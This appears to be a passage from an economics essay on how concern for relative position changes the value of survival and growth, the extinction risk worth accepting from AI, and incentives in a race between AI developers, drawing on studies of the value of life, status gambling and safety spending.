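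An experiment with office workers gives a rough estimate of the error. The workers chose a snack to eat a week later. Among those who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry when they ate, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten then too. Workers who had just eaten but would be hungry the following week should have chosen like the hungry group, but only 56% picked an unhealthy snack. They allowed for 30 of the 52 percentage points by which hunger changed choices, and missed about 40% of the effect.

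Loewenstein and his co-authors represent this error with a number α, which is 0 for someone who predicts their future tastes perfectly and 1 for someone who expects no change. If α is 0.4 for consumption too, and ζ is 0.8, the acceptable extinction risk is about 22%, between the 14% and 36% in the table. Snacks are weak evidence about wealth, because people have daily practice at predicting hunger but few have had their income multiplied several times over. They may therefore foresee adaptation to wealth less well.

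In the model that Loewenstein and colleagues build on this evidence, people spend too much early in life and save less than they had planned. As they get used to a higher standard of living, they also value extra income more and may work longer than they intended. Because they overestimate how much a raise will improve their lives, they accept dangerous work for too little extra pay, which makes the observed value of a year of life too low. If ζ = 0.8 and people don't foresee adapting, a planner who knew how far they would adapt would value a year of life at about 22 years' consumption instead of 6. In Jones's model of how long to run the AI, the planner stops once a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, so a planner who starts at 22 would never switch it on.

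We cannot tell from an economy's saving and growth whether its people get used to what they have, compare themselves with others, or do neither. Turri found that an economy whose people compare themselves with others grows at the same rate as an ordinary economy with a different curvature of utility. The same result holds for habits, and growth is the same whether or not people foresee their adaptation. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that economies grow at the same rate in the long run whether people compare themselves with their own past or with their neighbours. The two kinds of economy differ only after a disturbance. If a disaster destroys part of the capital stock, saving and growth fall for a time in both, but the initial fall is larger where people compare themselves with their own past.

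## Does comparison lower the value of survival as well as of growth?

The calculations so far assume that comparison with others lowers the value of extra consumption but not the value of being alive. If part of the value of a year of life also came from comparison, the planner would have less to lose from extinction as well as less to gain from growth, and the two effects might cancel. Economists and lawyers have debated a version of this question since 2001, because a government that regulates dangerous workplaces has to decide how much money a life is worth.

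### Buying safety alone and buying it together

American agencies take most of their figures for the value of a statistical life from the labour market. If wages are 2% lower in jobs where the yearly chance of dying at work is lower by one in a thousand, a worker on $50,000 gives up $1,000 a year for the safer job. A thousand such workers together give up $1 million a year and can expect one fewer death, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $1 million. Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, found agencies using values from $1.5 million to $5.8 million. They took $4 million as typical and argued that it was too low.

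Their reason is that a worker who gives up pay for safety falls behind everyone who doesn't. They imagine two workers, Smith and Jones, who each choose between a safe job at $300 a week and a risky one at $350. Safety is worth $100 a week to each of them, so the safe job looks better. But earning more than the other is also worth $100 to each, and earning less is as bad as losing $100. If Jones takes the safe job, Smith gets satisfaction worth $400 from a safe job and $450 from a risky one. If Jones takes the risky job, Smith gets $300 from a safe job and $350 from a risky one. Smith takes the risky job either way, and so does Jones. Each ends up with satisfaction worth $350, when both could have had $400. An economist watching them would conclude that they valued safety at less than $50 a week.

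A rule that made both workers' jobs safe would leave their relative positions unchanged, even if they paid for it in lower wages, as Frank and Sunstein assume they would. To calculate how much more workers would pay for safety under such a rule, Frank and Sunstein had two estimates of the comparison weight ζ, which they call the elasticity of position.

One estimate of ζ came from a Dutch survey, which implied that a family needs about 3.3% more income to make up for a 10% rise in everybody else's, so ζ is about a third. The other came from pay inside American firms, where an extra dollar of business raised pay by 70 cents for estate agents, 24 cents for car salespeople and less than 9 cents for research chemists. Frank and Sunstein think that people who work closely together care most about rank, so the best chemists accept less than they are worth in return for being at the top, and the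 weakest get extra pay for staying at the bottom. Estate agents see little of each other, so Frank and Sunstein attributed the agents' 30-cent shortfall to causes other than rank. They added 30 cents to the chemists' figure, which they had rounded up to 10. On this estimate, a chemist would be as happy with a $4,000 raise of their own as with $10,000 for everyone in the group, which makes ζ 0.6.

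People in the same firm usually share the same level of safety, so a safer job does not put anyone behind their colleagues. Frank and Sunstein assumed that colleagues make up half of the people a worker compares themselves with. The value of a statistical life should then rise by 17% on the Dutch estimate, from $4 million to $4.7 million, and by 75% on the chemists' estimate, to $7 million.

These increases have the same form as in Jones's model, where comparison raised the planner's value of a year of life by a factor of 1/(1−ζ). Dividing $4 million by 0.85 gives $4.7 million and dividing it by 0.57 gives $7 million, so the implied weights ζ are about 0.15 and 0.43. They are lower than a third and 0.6 because half of the comparison group already shares the cost.

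The lower figure is slightly too small. With ζ at a third, someone willing to give up $1,000 alone should be willing to give up $1,500 if everyone does, because the fall in other people's consumption makes up for a third of the loss. Frank and Sunstein added a third where they should have divided by two thirds. The division adds 50%, or 25% if colleagues are half of the comparison group, and the 25% increase would make the lower figure $5 million. An earlier working paper with the same title, Sunstein and Frank (2000), recommended raising values "conservatively, by 25 to 50 percent". The upper figure of $7 million already agrees with the division. If ζ were 1, a cost that everybody bore equally would hurt nobody, and safety would come "essentially for free", a conclusion that Frank and Sunstein reject as extreme.

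These corrections raise Jones's value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 7 or 10.5. In his model of how long to run the AI, the planner stops once the value reaches 10, so with the larger correction alone the planner would never run the AI. The model's threshold of ζ = 0.4 assumes that a worker's danger pay leaves the reference level unchanged. If half of the comparison group are colleagues who earn the same danger pay, a year of life is worth 6(1−ζ/2)/(1−ζ) years of consumption to the planner, and the threshold rises to 0.57.

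### Kniesner and Viscusi's reply

The economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi (2002) rejected the correction in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*. They saw no reason to believe that relative position matters much, either to personal decisions or to the evaluation of regulations. They objected that wage data don't show whom a worker compares with, so a researcher has to choose the group in advance and may choose wrongly. They also objected that people may compare safety as well as income, in which case the two effects could offset each other.

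The executive summary of a working-paper version also notes that almost doubling the value of a statistical life would change the verdict on few regulations. That may be true of regulations whose benefits are far above or far below their costs. But a rise from 6 to 10 is enough to reverse the decision of Jones's planner to use the AI.

Viscusi and Kniesner (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*, then tested the idea on wage data for full-time, non-farm workers aged 18 to 65 from the 1997 Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. They matched each worker to the average death rate from 1992 to 1997 in one of 720 combinations of industry and occupation. The mean rate was 4 deaths a year per 100,000 workers. They estimated how wages vary with the death rate among workers of similar education, race, marital status and union membership, and obtained a value of a statistical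 life of about $4.7 million.

Kniesner and Viscusi next controlled for the worker's rank in the state's wage distribution, either among all workers or among those of the same sex. They reasoned that if Frank and Sunstein were right, workers accept too little danger pay because the extra money also raises their rank, so holding rank constant should raise the estimated value of life. Instead, the estimate fell by 25% to 33%. They concluded that the usual estimates do not undervalue safety.

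It is hard to learn much from this result, because a worker's rank in the state is nearly a restatement of the wage that the equation is supposed to explain. Suppose two workers are alike except that one earns $190 a year more for a more dangerous job. The higher-paid worker also ranks slightly higher, so an equation that includes rank attributes part of the $190 to rank instead of danger. The estimated danger pay would therefore tend to fall even if nobody cared about rank. Kniesner and Viscusi knew that the problem gets worse as the comparison group gets larger, and chose the state as a compromise. They also tried other groups, including people of similar age and education, and found no significant effect.

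Wage data also record only the choices people make while others' wages stay the same. Frank and Sunstein's claim is about how much pay workers would give up for safety if everyone else did too. A union contract is the nearest thing to a shared choice, and American union members do get more extra pay for a given risk than other workers. This fits Frank and Sunstein's argument, but unions may simply bargain harder or know more about the dangers.

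The chemists' estimate is weaker than the Dutch one. According to *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a separate response to Frank and Sunstein, it implies that people would give up $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop their colleagues getting the same raise, and only a minority of people behave like that. Many would pay to raise a colleague's salary. Firms may also compress pay for reasons unrelated to rank, such as insuring workers against turning out to be less productive than they hoped. *Wage comparisons in and out of the firm* (2013), a study of French workers and their employers, found that people with the same wage were happier when the median wage in their firm was higher, perhaps because they took it as a sign of their own future pay. It also found that comparison with others matters, so how people feel about their colleagues' pay may be a poor guide to how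 they feel about everyone else's.

Both sides assume that the labour market pays people for danger, which the economist Peter Dorman disputes. Two blog posts that take up his criticism, *Risk without reward* (2023) and *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), object to the statistical work behind the official values and to newspaper accounts that present danger pay as established fact. If Dorman is right, a small wage difference between safe and dangerous jobs may show only that workers in dangerous jobs have few alternatives, and v = 6 is much less certain than the corrections to it. Among economists who accept the method, estimates from studies that follow the same workers over time run from about $7 million to $12 million. By Jones's arithmetic, v is then between 4.4 and 7.5, a range about as wide as the correction for a modest ζ.

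Frank and Sunstein argue that concern for relative position creates a coordination problem, in reply to some critics who would leave it out of policy because governments should not indulge envy. When every job applicant buys an expensive suit to look better than the others, all of them might vote to limit the price of suits, even if none of them is envious. The critics' objection is even weaker for AI growth, because nobody is proposing to stop a neighbour from getting rich. The planner only has to avoid counting gains in relative position when nobody's relative position has improved.

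### How far the value of being alive would have to shrink

A one-off gain shows most simply what depends on this dispute. Suppose that AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 50 on its first day, and that without AI consumption would stay at today's level. The calculation is again a new one. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth ū today and ū + (1−ζ) ln 50 after the gain. The planner accepts an extinction risk p if the second figure multiplied by 1 − p is at least as large as the first. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

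p = (1−ζ) ln 50 / [ū + (1−ζ) ln 50]

The logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. When the value of being alive, ū, is 6, the planner accepts a risk of up to 39% if nobody compares and up to 28% if ζ is 0.4. The table shows the results for lower values of ū.

| Comparison weight ζ | ū = 6 | ū = 4.8 | ū = 3.6 | ū = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 45% | 52% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 39% | 47% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 33% | 39% | 44% |

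At ζ = 0.4, the acceptable risk returns to 39% if ū falls by 40%, to 3.6. At ζ = 0.2, it returns to 39% if ū falls by 20%, to 4.8. The two effects cancel because p depends only on the ratio of ū to 1−ζ. If ū falls further, comparison makes the planner more willing to gamble than if nobody compared. For example, at ζ = 0.4 and ū = 3, the acceptable risk is 44%.

The break-even point does not depend on curvature. With γ = 2 and Wendner's form of comparison, the same 50-fold gain justifies a risk of 14% without comparison and 9% at ζ = 0.4. If the value of being alive also falls by 40%, the justified risk returns to 14%. In Jones's model of how long to run the AI, a matching fall in the value of being alive removes the threshold, and a planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 40 years, the same as without comparison.

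Some of the objections to Frank and Sunstein imply a fall of exactly this size. Kniesner and Viscusi note that a worker who faces the average risk earns only about $190 a year for it, too little to buy any status. If so, workers value danger pay only for the goods it buys, and a 1% raise is worth 0.01 × (1−ζ) to them instead of 0.01. If they ask for six years' consumption in return for a year of life, the value of that year, ū, must be 6(1−ζ). At ζ = 0.4 that is 3.6, and the acceptable risk is 39%. The result is the same if workers compare themselves only with colleagues who earn the same danger pay. If colleagues are half of the comparison group, as Frank and Sunstein assumed, ū is 4.8 and the acceptable risk is 33%.

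The argument that a $190 raise brings little status seems weak, because its other benefits are also small and the correction depends on the ratio between status and those benefits. In the most dangerous jobs in the sample, with about 25 deaths per 100,000 workers, the same calculation gives danger pay of nearly $1,200 a year, which neighbours might well notice. The point about colleagues is better, because workers in the same firm do share their risks and the pay for them.

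### Whether people value life itself by comparison

The objections about danger pay concern how to infer ū from wages. A more radical possibility is that people value being alive partly by comparison with others, so that each person's loss is smaller if everyone dies than if only that person dies.

People may care about living longer than others do. Someone who dies at 40 misses decades that their friends go on to enjoy, but if everyone died at once, nobody would be left behind. Frank and Sunstein assume that people compare incomes more than they compare health and safety. According to *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, other assumptions could reverse their conclusion about safety rules. Frank and Sunstein defend their assumption by arguing that other people's safety is hard to see and that people want safety mostly for its own sake. In *Robert Frank's Reply to My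 Reply to*, part of an exchange with the economist David Friedman, Frank calls the demand for health and safety "among the least positional of all demands". Survey evidence also suggests that people compare safety less than income. If the comparison weight were 0.1 on being alive and 0.4 on consumption, ū would fall only to 5.4 and the acceptable risk would rise from 28% to 30%.

If people compared their lifespans with other people's, AI medicine would also be worth less. In Jones's second model, that medicine justified a much larger risk. If a year of life matters less when everybody gets it, the planner should discount the years gained as well as the years lost, so the medical case for AI would be no stronger than before.

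A loss that everybody shares may hurt less for other reasons. Frank and Sunstein concede that a workplace risk probably seems less objectionable where similar risks are common, but this describes how people feel while running the risk. If every worker in a factory faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the expected number of deaths is the same whether they know the risk is shared or each believes they alone face it. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, but it would also destroy the children, friends and continuing work that people who die in the ordinary way usually leave behind. A parent might accept a 1% risk of death for a large raise and refuse the same risk to the whole family. If such concerns made a year of life worth 7.5 units instead of 6, the acceptable risk at ζ = 0.4 would be 24%.

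The broadest argument is that most of what people enjoy may be their rank, in work, friendship and love as much as in shopping. When a worker dies, somebody else moves up to fill the worker's place, so society loses less than the worker does. The planner should then leave out the part of the worker's 6 units that comes from rank.

This argument doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves nobody to move up in rank. If the pleasures of high rank and the pains of low rank cancel across the population, a person of average rank gets no net benefit from rank, and the 6 units never included one. If they don't cancel, because most people find some group or skill in which they do well, then people enjoy rank on average, and extinction ends that enjoyment too. The planner would have reason to lower ū only if the workers whose choices produced the estimate had unusually high rank, and workers in dangerous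 jobs probably don't.

Someone who accepts the argument could still apply it only to the part of life that people judge by comparison. Time with an infant, Frank and Sunstein's example of the other part, keeps much of its value however many other parents have it. Extinction would end both parts. Suppose half the value of being alive comes from things people compare. If the comparison weight on that half is 0.4, the same as for consumption, ū falls by a fifth to 4.8 and the acceptable risk is 33%. To bring the risk back to 39%, the weight on that half would have to be 0.8, twice the weight on consumption.

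## Concern for rank as a reason to take risks

In Frank and Sunstein's account, workers took dangerous jobs because the extra pay put them ahead of other people. Concern for position can also make people want to take a fair bet, one whose gains and losses average out to zero. This doesn't happen when position is measured by the ratio c/C, as in the growth models. With other people's consumption fixed, losing $10,000 still hurts more than winning $10,000 helps, so people turn down the bet. But some people may care about their rank, the share of the population they are ahead of, and rank can rise much faster than wealth when many people are only slightly wealthier than they are.

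Suppose that 10% of people have less than $20,000, 20% have less than $30,000 and 60% have less than $40,000. Someone with $30,000 who bets $10,000 on a coin toss ends up ahead of 10% of people if they lose and 60% if they win. On average, the bet puts them ahead of 35% of people, compared with 20% before it, because four times as many people are within $10,000 above them as within $10,000 below.

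The person might even accept some risk of extinction to make this bet. Suppose being alive is worth 6 units and rank adds up to 1 more, with the full unit going to someone ahead of everybody. The person has 6.2 units without the bet and expects 6.35 with it. They would accept an extinction risk p as long as (1 − p) × 6.35 is at least 6.2, so p can be up to about 2.4%. If being ahead of everybody added only half a unit, the limit would be 1.2%. These calculations leave out what the money buys. With logarithmic utility of wealth, the possible loss of $10,000 outweighs the possible gain by 0.06 units, which cuts the acceptable risk from 2.4% to 1.4%.

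A planner would accept no risk at all. In a town of 100 people, a gambler who wins passes 40 neighbours, each of whom drops one place. A gambler who loses falls behind 10, each of whom moves up one. With even odds, the gambler gains 15 places on average and the neighbours together lose 15. Somebody always occupies every place, so the total value of the places stays the same even if some matter more than others, for instance because coming last is humiliating.

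### From lottery tickets to a society that keeps gambling

In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that each extra dollar adds less and less utility at low wealth, more and more over a middle stretch, and less and less again at high wealth. Someone at the start of the middle stretch would insure against ruin and gamble on reaching the top of it. They suggested that this stretch might correspond to moving from a lower social class to a higher one. But they tied it to fixed amounts of money, so after enough growth everybody would be beyond it.

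Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, made the stretch depend on rank instead. In his simplest case, a person with wealth w has utility u(w) + βF(w), where F(w) is the share of people with less and β is the value of full rank. The person accepts small fair bets when

u″(w) + βf′(w) > 0

Here f(w) is the density of people at wealth w. The first term is negative because extra money matters less as wealth rises. The second is positive where the density is rising, meaning that more people are slightly richer than slightly poorer. If wealth has a single most common level, only people below that level can want to gamble, and the poorest of them still won't, because losing money would hurt them too much. The range of wealth where people want to gamble moves up as the whole country gets richer.

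Robson's condition also shows which societies are prone to gambling. In a pyramid-shaped society, perhaps like feudalism, each level of wealth has fewer people than the one below, so nobody gains rank on average from a fair bet. In a nearly equal society, a small win takes a person past almost everyone. People in Friedman and Savage's middle stretch would tend to gamble their way out of it, but the published version of Robson's paper, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* (1992), finds that a stable distribution of wealth can include a middle class.

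Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, assume that high status makes money more useful, partly because it gives people access to clubs and friends that cost money to enjoy. Suppose that two people have $5 each and only one can hold a high position. Utility is the square root of consumption, doubled for the holder of the position. If they trade, the holder pays the other $3, leaving $2 and $8, and each has a utility of 2.83. If they instead toss a coin, and the winner gets the position and $8 while the loser gets $2, the winner has a utility of 5.66 and the loser 1.41. The average is 3.54, so both prefer the coin toss to the trade.

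A planner who added up everyone's utilities would choose the same unequal split, so gambling for status can raise everyone's expected welfare. However, this result requires people to pay for the positions they take. When rank follows income, a winner pushes others down without compensating them, and Becker and colleagues find that the market may produce more or less inequality than the planner wants. Even a planner who wanted more inequality could create it with a lottery, without putting anyone's life at risk.

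Ray and Robson (2012), in *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking*, follow families over many generations, in a growth model where people care about both consumption and rank. The society settles into gambling that recurs in every generation, for these reasons:

1. Investment has diminishing returns. Poor families gain more from each dollar they invest than rich ones do, so families' wealth converges.
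2. If nobody gambled, consumption would converge too. Anyone who consumed slightly more than the rest would then be ahead of almost everybody.
3. Fair bets become irresistible. A 99% chance of winning $1 against a 1% chance of losing $99 would take a person from the middle to the top 99 times in 100.
4. Everybody has the same reason to bet, so their gambles spread consumption out. The spreading stops when an extra dollar brings just enough rank to make up for its diminishing value.
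5. People gamble only with what they consume, because diminishing returns make a gamble on investment lose money on average. Everyone invests the same amount, the next generation starts out equal, and the gambling begins again.

An earlier draft of *Status, Intertemporal Choice and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2010) adapts Voltaire's remark about God: "if inequality did not exist, it would be necessary to invent it."

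Their conditions can be solved when utility of consumption is logarithmic and full rank is worth 1 unit of utility. People then gamble until consumption ranges from 43% to 137% of the average. Gambling does not raise average rank, because the average person is ahead of half the population either way. In expectation, it leaves each person as badly off as a 3% cut in consumption would. These percentages are the same at every level of average income, so multiplying everyone's income by ten would not stop people gambling.

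The simple version of the model wrongly puts median consumption above the average. In real countries, the average is higher because a few people are very rich. Ray and Robson point out that the model can match this if each step up in rank is worth more than the last.

Ray and Robson apply the theory to risky careers as well as lotteries. People try to become professional basketball players, open restaurants even though half of new ones close within six months, or join drug gangs that pay about the minimum wage and carry a real risk of being murdered. Ray and Robson acknowledge that such people may overestimate their chances.

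The theory also limits the appeal of the coin toss in the first example. Once people have gambled as much as they want, one more fair bet is worth nothing to them, so they would accept no risk of extinction to make it. The person with $30,000 would do better to find the same bet somewhere safer. In Ray and Robson's model, concern for rank leads people to gamble on moderate gains and losses, but they avoid any bet that could take them below the bottom of the range and buy insurance against falling there.

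### Experiments on rank and gambling

In *Rank matters*, Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014) tested how rank affects the investment choices of 180 students in Gothenburg, who were in groups of ten. Each student started with 15,000 tokens and chose investments in twelve rounds. The investments all had an average return of zero but differed in their pattern of risk. One lost 15 tokens five times out of six and otherwise won 75. Another won 15 five times out of six and otherwise lost 75. A third won or lost 20 with equal chances.

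Some groups earned money in proportion to their own tokens and never saw how the others were doing. Other groups earned money the same way but saw everyone's rank. In a third set of groups, only the top five earned money, from 500 Swedish kronor for first place down to 100 for fifth.

When the prizes depended on rank, the student in last place put about 23 percentage points more of their portfolio into long shots than the leader did. When students saw the ranking but it had no effect on their pay, the gap was still 18 points, and it widened in the last three rounds. These gaps are large, since long shots made up only about a fifth of the average portfolio. Leaders preferred the investment that usually won a little and occasionally lost a lot. Students who didn't see the ranking showed neither pattern, which suggests that low-ranked students chose long shots more because they saw their rank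 than because they had lost tokens.

The experiment also offered each investment in two versions, one in which a single die decided the result for everybody and one in which each student had their own die. Dijk and colleagues expected students who were behind to choose their own die, since a shared result does less to change the ranking. Instead, students in every group split their investments about equally between the two versions. This is not a strong test, because even a shared die changes the ranking among people who have invested different amounts. Still, it gives no sign that people who gamble for rank deliberately choose the bets that would change it.

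Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013), in *Last-Place Aversion*, tested whether people especially dislike being last. They put 84 people in groups of six and gave the members of each group different balances, from $1.75 to $3.00 in steps of 25 cents. Each person then chose between a guaranteed 13 cents and a lottery with a 75% chance of winning 50 cents and a 25% chance of losing $1. The two options were worth the same on average. Over nine rounds, each with new random balances, people chose the lottery 59% of the time. The person in last place chose it about 13 percentage points more often than the top four did, while people in first and second place were not especially likely to choose it.

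Bunching can't explain this result, because the balances were evenly spaced. But the person in last place can't fall any further, which makes the lottery a better bet for rank. Allowing for this reduced the gap to 11 points and weakened the evidence. When balances carried over from round to round, the person in fifth place also gambled more than those ranked higher.

Later tests cast doubt on last-place aversion. Camerer and others (2016), in *Science*, failed to replicate the finding by Kuziemko and colleagues. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2025), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also found no last-place aversion in their replication, but did find it when they changed the design so that people kept the same rank from round to round. Their experiments involved changes to other people's incomes, not gambling. Dijk and colleagues' results are better evidence that being behind makes people take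 chances, though the stakes were a few hundred kronor and nobody could lose more than tokens.

### Shared dangers and private leads

The coin toss raises the person's average rank only because everybody else's wealth stays the same. If one coin instead raised or lowered everyone's wealth by a third, the person with $30,000 could still end up with $20,000 or $40,000, but would be ahead of 20% of people either way. They would lose 0.06 units on average and gain no rank, so they would refuse the toss even with no danger of extinction.

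AI growth that raised everyone's income in proportion would be like the shared coin. It would leave every rank unchanged, so concern for rank gives nobody a reason to risk extinction for it. But a company or country that got far ahead by developing AI first would gain rank for itself, while extinction would kill everyone. Someone who cared only about their own life and rank would treat a 2.4% risk of extinction like a 2.4% risk of dying alone. In the town of 100 people, the town loses about 15 units in expectation from the extinction risk, while the gambler gains 0.15 units from the bet at the neighbours' expense.

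People who stay out of an ordinary investment boom lose rank if it succeeds and gain rank if it collapses. Ray and Robson ask how people who care about rank would behave when everyone who joins a gamble shares its outcome, but leave the question to later research. People who refuse to take part in developing AI would fall behind if it went well, but if it caused extinction, they would die with everyone else and gain no rank. Concern for rank could therefore draw them into a gamble that they would all prefer nobody to take.

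For ordinary gambles, Robson proposes a tax that charges winners for the rank they take from others and compensates losers for the rank they give up. This tax removes the private reason to accept fair bets, provided wealth is not already too equal for everyone's good. A tax on extinction risk would have to be collected before the gamble, because nobody would be alive to pay it if the gamble ended in extinction.

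In Robson's account, the people most willing to gamble are those slightly less wealthy than a large group of others. The poorest are less willing because they can't afford to lose, and the richest because they have few people left to pass. Someone ahead of 99% of the population could gain at most 0.01 units from rank and would accept an extinction risk of no more than about 0.14% for that gain. Concern for rank in the whole population therefore gives the wealthy people who run AI companies almost no reason to gamble.

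They may care much more about their rank among one another. For the second of five rivals, moving to first place is worth a quarter of a unit, because it means being ahead of all four others instead of three. If the move were certain, it would justify an extinction risk of up to 3.6%. A leader who expected to fall to last place by holding back would accept a risk of up to 14% to stay first. The fear of losing a lead may therefore be a stronger reason to gamble than the hope of gaining one. These figures assume that being first among five rivals is worth as much as being first in the whole country, which may overstate or understate its value.

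## Competition for position and neglect of safety

If every rival takes a risk to get ahead, their ranking may not change, but all of them are in more danger. The economist Thomas Schelling saw this in ice hockey. Players skate without helmets when the choice is theirs, but in secret ballots they almost always vote to require helmets for everyone. Robert Frank explains why in a Taipei Times column (2005). A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which slightly improves his team's chance of winning but raises his risk of injury. When the other team's players do the same, the advantage disappears and everyone is more likely to be injured.

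Competition for position arises only if people care more about how they compare with others in some things than in others. Frank (2005) describes two choices in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most say they would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. So each household has a reason to give up time off for a bigger house. When they all do, nobody's house ranks any higher and everybody has less time off.

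Frank considers this the same problem as a military arms race. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, but a country with fewer weapons may lose its independence, so both rivals buy weapons and neither is safer. If relative position mattered equally for weapons and consumption, there would be no race, because a country would lose as much from falling behind in one as it gained from getting ahead in the other.

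Such a race can make people less safe when families buy heavier cars, because a heavier car protects the family inside it but endangers everyone else. In the 2004 lecture *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank notes that American families who buy a 2,500-pound car now share the road with vehicles of 6,000 pounds or more. Someone in a collision with one of these vehicles is about five times as likely to die.

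### A race between two developers

A hockey player without a helmet endangers only himself, but a careless AI developer might kill everyone. A simple game with made-up numbers illustrates the effect of this risk. Two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. Being alive is worth 6 units to each. Being ahead adds 0.3 units, about as much as a 35% rise in consumption under logarithmic utility, and being behind subtracts 0.3. A developer gets ahead only by rushing while its rival is careful. Each developer that rushes adds 2 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The table gives one developer's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

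| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| Rush | 6.17 | 5.76 |

If two developers are both careful, each gets 6 units. A developer that rushes alone has a 98% chance of 6.3 units, an expected 6.17. If its rival rushes, a careful developer has a 98% chance of 5.7 units, an expected 5.59, while one that also rushes has a 96% chance of 6 units, an expected 5.76. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is better by about 0.17 units whatever the rival does, so both rush and expect 5.76 units instead of 6.

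Half of the loss comes from competing for position, and half comes from the danger each developer poses to the other. If each developer endangered only itself, as hockey players do, both would still rush, but they would end up with 5.88 instead of 5.76.

Each developer has an incentive to rush as long as doing so adds less than about 4.8 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Just below that limit, both would rush and together add a risk of nearly 10%, though neither would gain a lead. The rest of the world would share the risk with no chance of gaining a lead. If each developer adds 2 percentage points, the expected number of deaths in a population of 8 billion is 320 million.

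The race might still be worth its risk if it made everybody richer. With a 4% chance of extinction, each person would have to gain at least 0.25 units of utility. Under logarithmic utility, this requires a 28% rise in everyone's consumption if people don't compare their consumption with others', but a 52% rise if the comparison weight (ζ) is 0.4. Comparison can therefore make a race more likely and its gains less valuable.

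### Whether comparison makes economies grow too fast

Economists disagree about whether concern for position also speeds up growth across a whole economy. The most pessimistic model is in *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth* (Cooper and García-Peñalosa, 1998; Peter Funk later joined as a co-author). Consumers buy a normal good, which they value for itself, and a status good, which benefits them only if they buy more of it than others in their group. Companies employ researchers to improve either good. A better status good confers more prestige. For example, a fashionable pair of running shoes might make a friend envious when an ordinary pair would not.

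Suppose a group has five members, and each person someone outranks adds 0.1 units to their utility, while each person who outranks them takes 0.1 away. By the model's formulas, members spend 31% of their budgets on the status good, or 50% if prestige doubles. The gains and losses from rank cancel out within the group, leaving only the lost spending on normal goods. With prestige doubled, each member loses as much utility as they would from a 55% cut in their consumption of the normal good.

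In Cooper and García-Peñalosa's model, as people spend more on status goods, improving those goods becomes more profitable and researchers move into that work. Progress in normal goods eventually stops, and wellbeing falls even though innovation continues. They accept that this result is extreme and depends on their utility function. With other functions, wellbeing might keep rising in the long run, though more slowly than it could.

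Concern for position can also slow growth. Cooper and García-Peñalosa mention a 1996 model by Fershtman, Murphy and Weiss in which the jobs that drive growth carry high status, so rich people with little ability take them.

Under the folk theorem, a market economy grows at the rate a planner would choose. Turri finds that market growth is too fast in the long run only if comparison matters more as people get richer, which happens when the elasticity η is below 1. If capital returns 5% and people discount the future at 1%, a market economy grows at 4% a year in the long run, while a planner would choose 2% at η = 0.5. People also work too much. Their hours settle at a constant level as wages rise, while the planner would let hours fall towards zero. Even then, the result depends on how an economy innovates. In a model by Liu, Mian and Sufi, very low interest rates can reduce growth, so people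 who save too much to keep up with others may slow growth.

If Turri's alternative is right, what people would pay for AI growth is a poor guide to what it is worth. With η = 0.5 and a weight that starts at 0.2, an individual who already has 55 times today's consumption values a small increase in consumption about 15 times as highly as the planner does. Companies would see strong demand for further growth long after it had stopped doing people much good.

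### What safety costs when everybody pays for it

People also compare their consumption with that of others, so paying for safety reduces their wellbeing less when the whole society pays and nobody falls behind. Frank and Sunstein made the same argument about workplace safety.

Jones estimated in 2025 how much a society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI. At the official value of $10 million a life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. In his main case, the risk is 1% and arrives once, after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP and is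 zero in a third of them.

These estimates leave out people's comparisons with others. If everyone gives up 15.8% of their consumption and ζ is 0.4, each person loses about as much wellbeing as from a 10% cut that they alone take. Solving Jones's equation again with Wendner's form of comparison gives a best spending level of about 18% of GDP at ζ = 0.2 and 21% at ζ = 0.4. Setting ζ to one third has the same effect as raising the value of life to $15 million, for which Jones calculates a best level of 20.2%. The extra spending buys little safety, with a remaining risk of 0.61% at ζ = 0.4 instead of 0.67%, because spending 15.8% already removes most of the risk that money can remove.

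The effect is proportionally larger when the case for spending is marginal. If the extinction risk were 0.2%, optimal spending in Jones's equation would be zero, but a comparison weight above about 0.15 would make it positive.

Brekke and Howarth (1998), in *The Social Contingency of Wants*, found a much larger effect on climate policy. They added comparison to William Nordhaus's well-known model of the economy and the climate. Without comparison, the best policy allows the world to warm by 4.6°C by 2195. With a comparison weight of 0.75, it limits warming to 2.8°C. Much of the difference arises because people work and produce less, with the share of waking time spent at work falling from 34% to 11%. Brekke and Howarth chose the weight of 0.75 as an extreme case to illustrate the mechanism, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what policy should be. The effect might not carry over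 to AI safety spending, since nobody would have to work less to pay for it.

This argument assumes that people who pay for safety compare themselves mainly with others who also pay, as citizens of the same country might. But a developer that pays for safety while its rival does not falls behind that rival, so comparison discourages developers from acting alone.

### Races for profit or security

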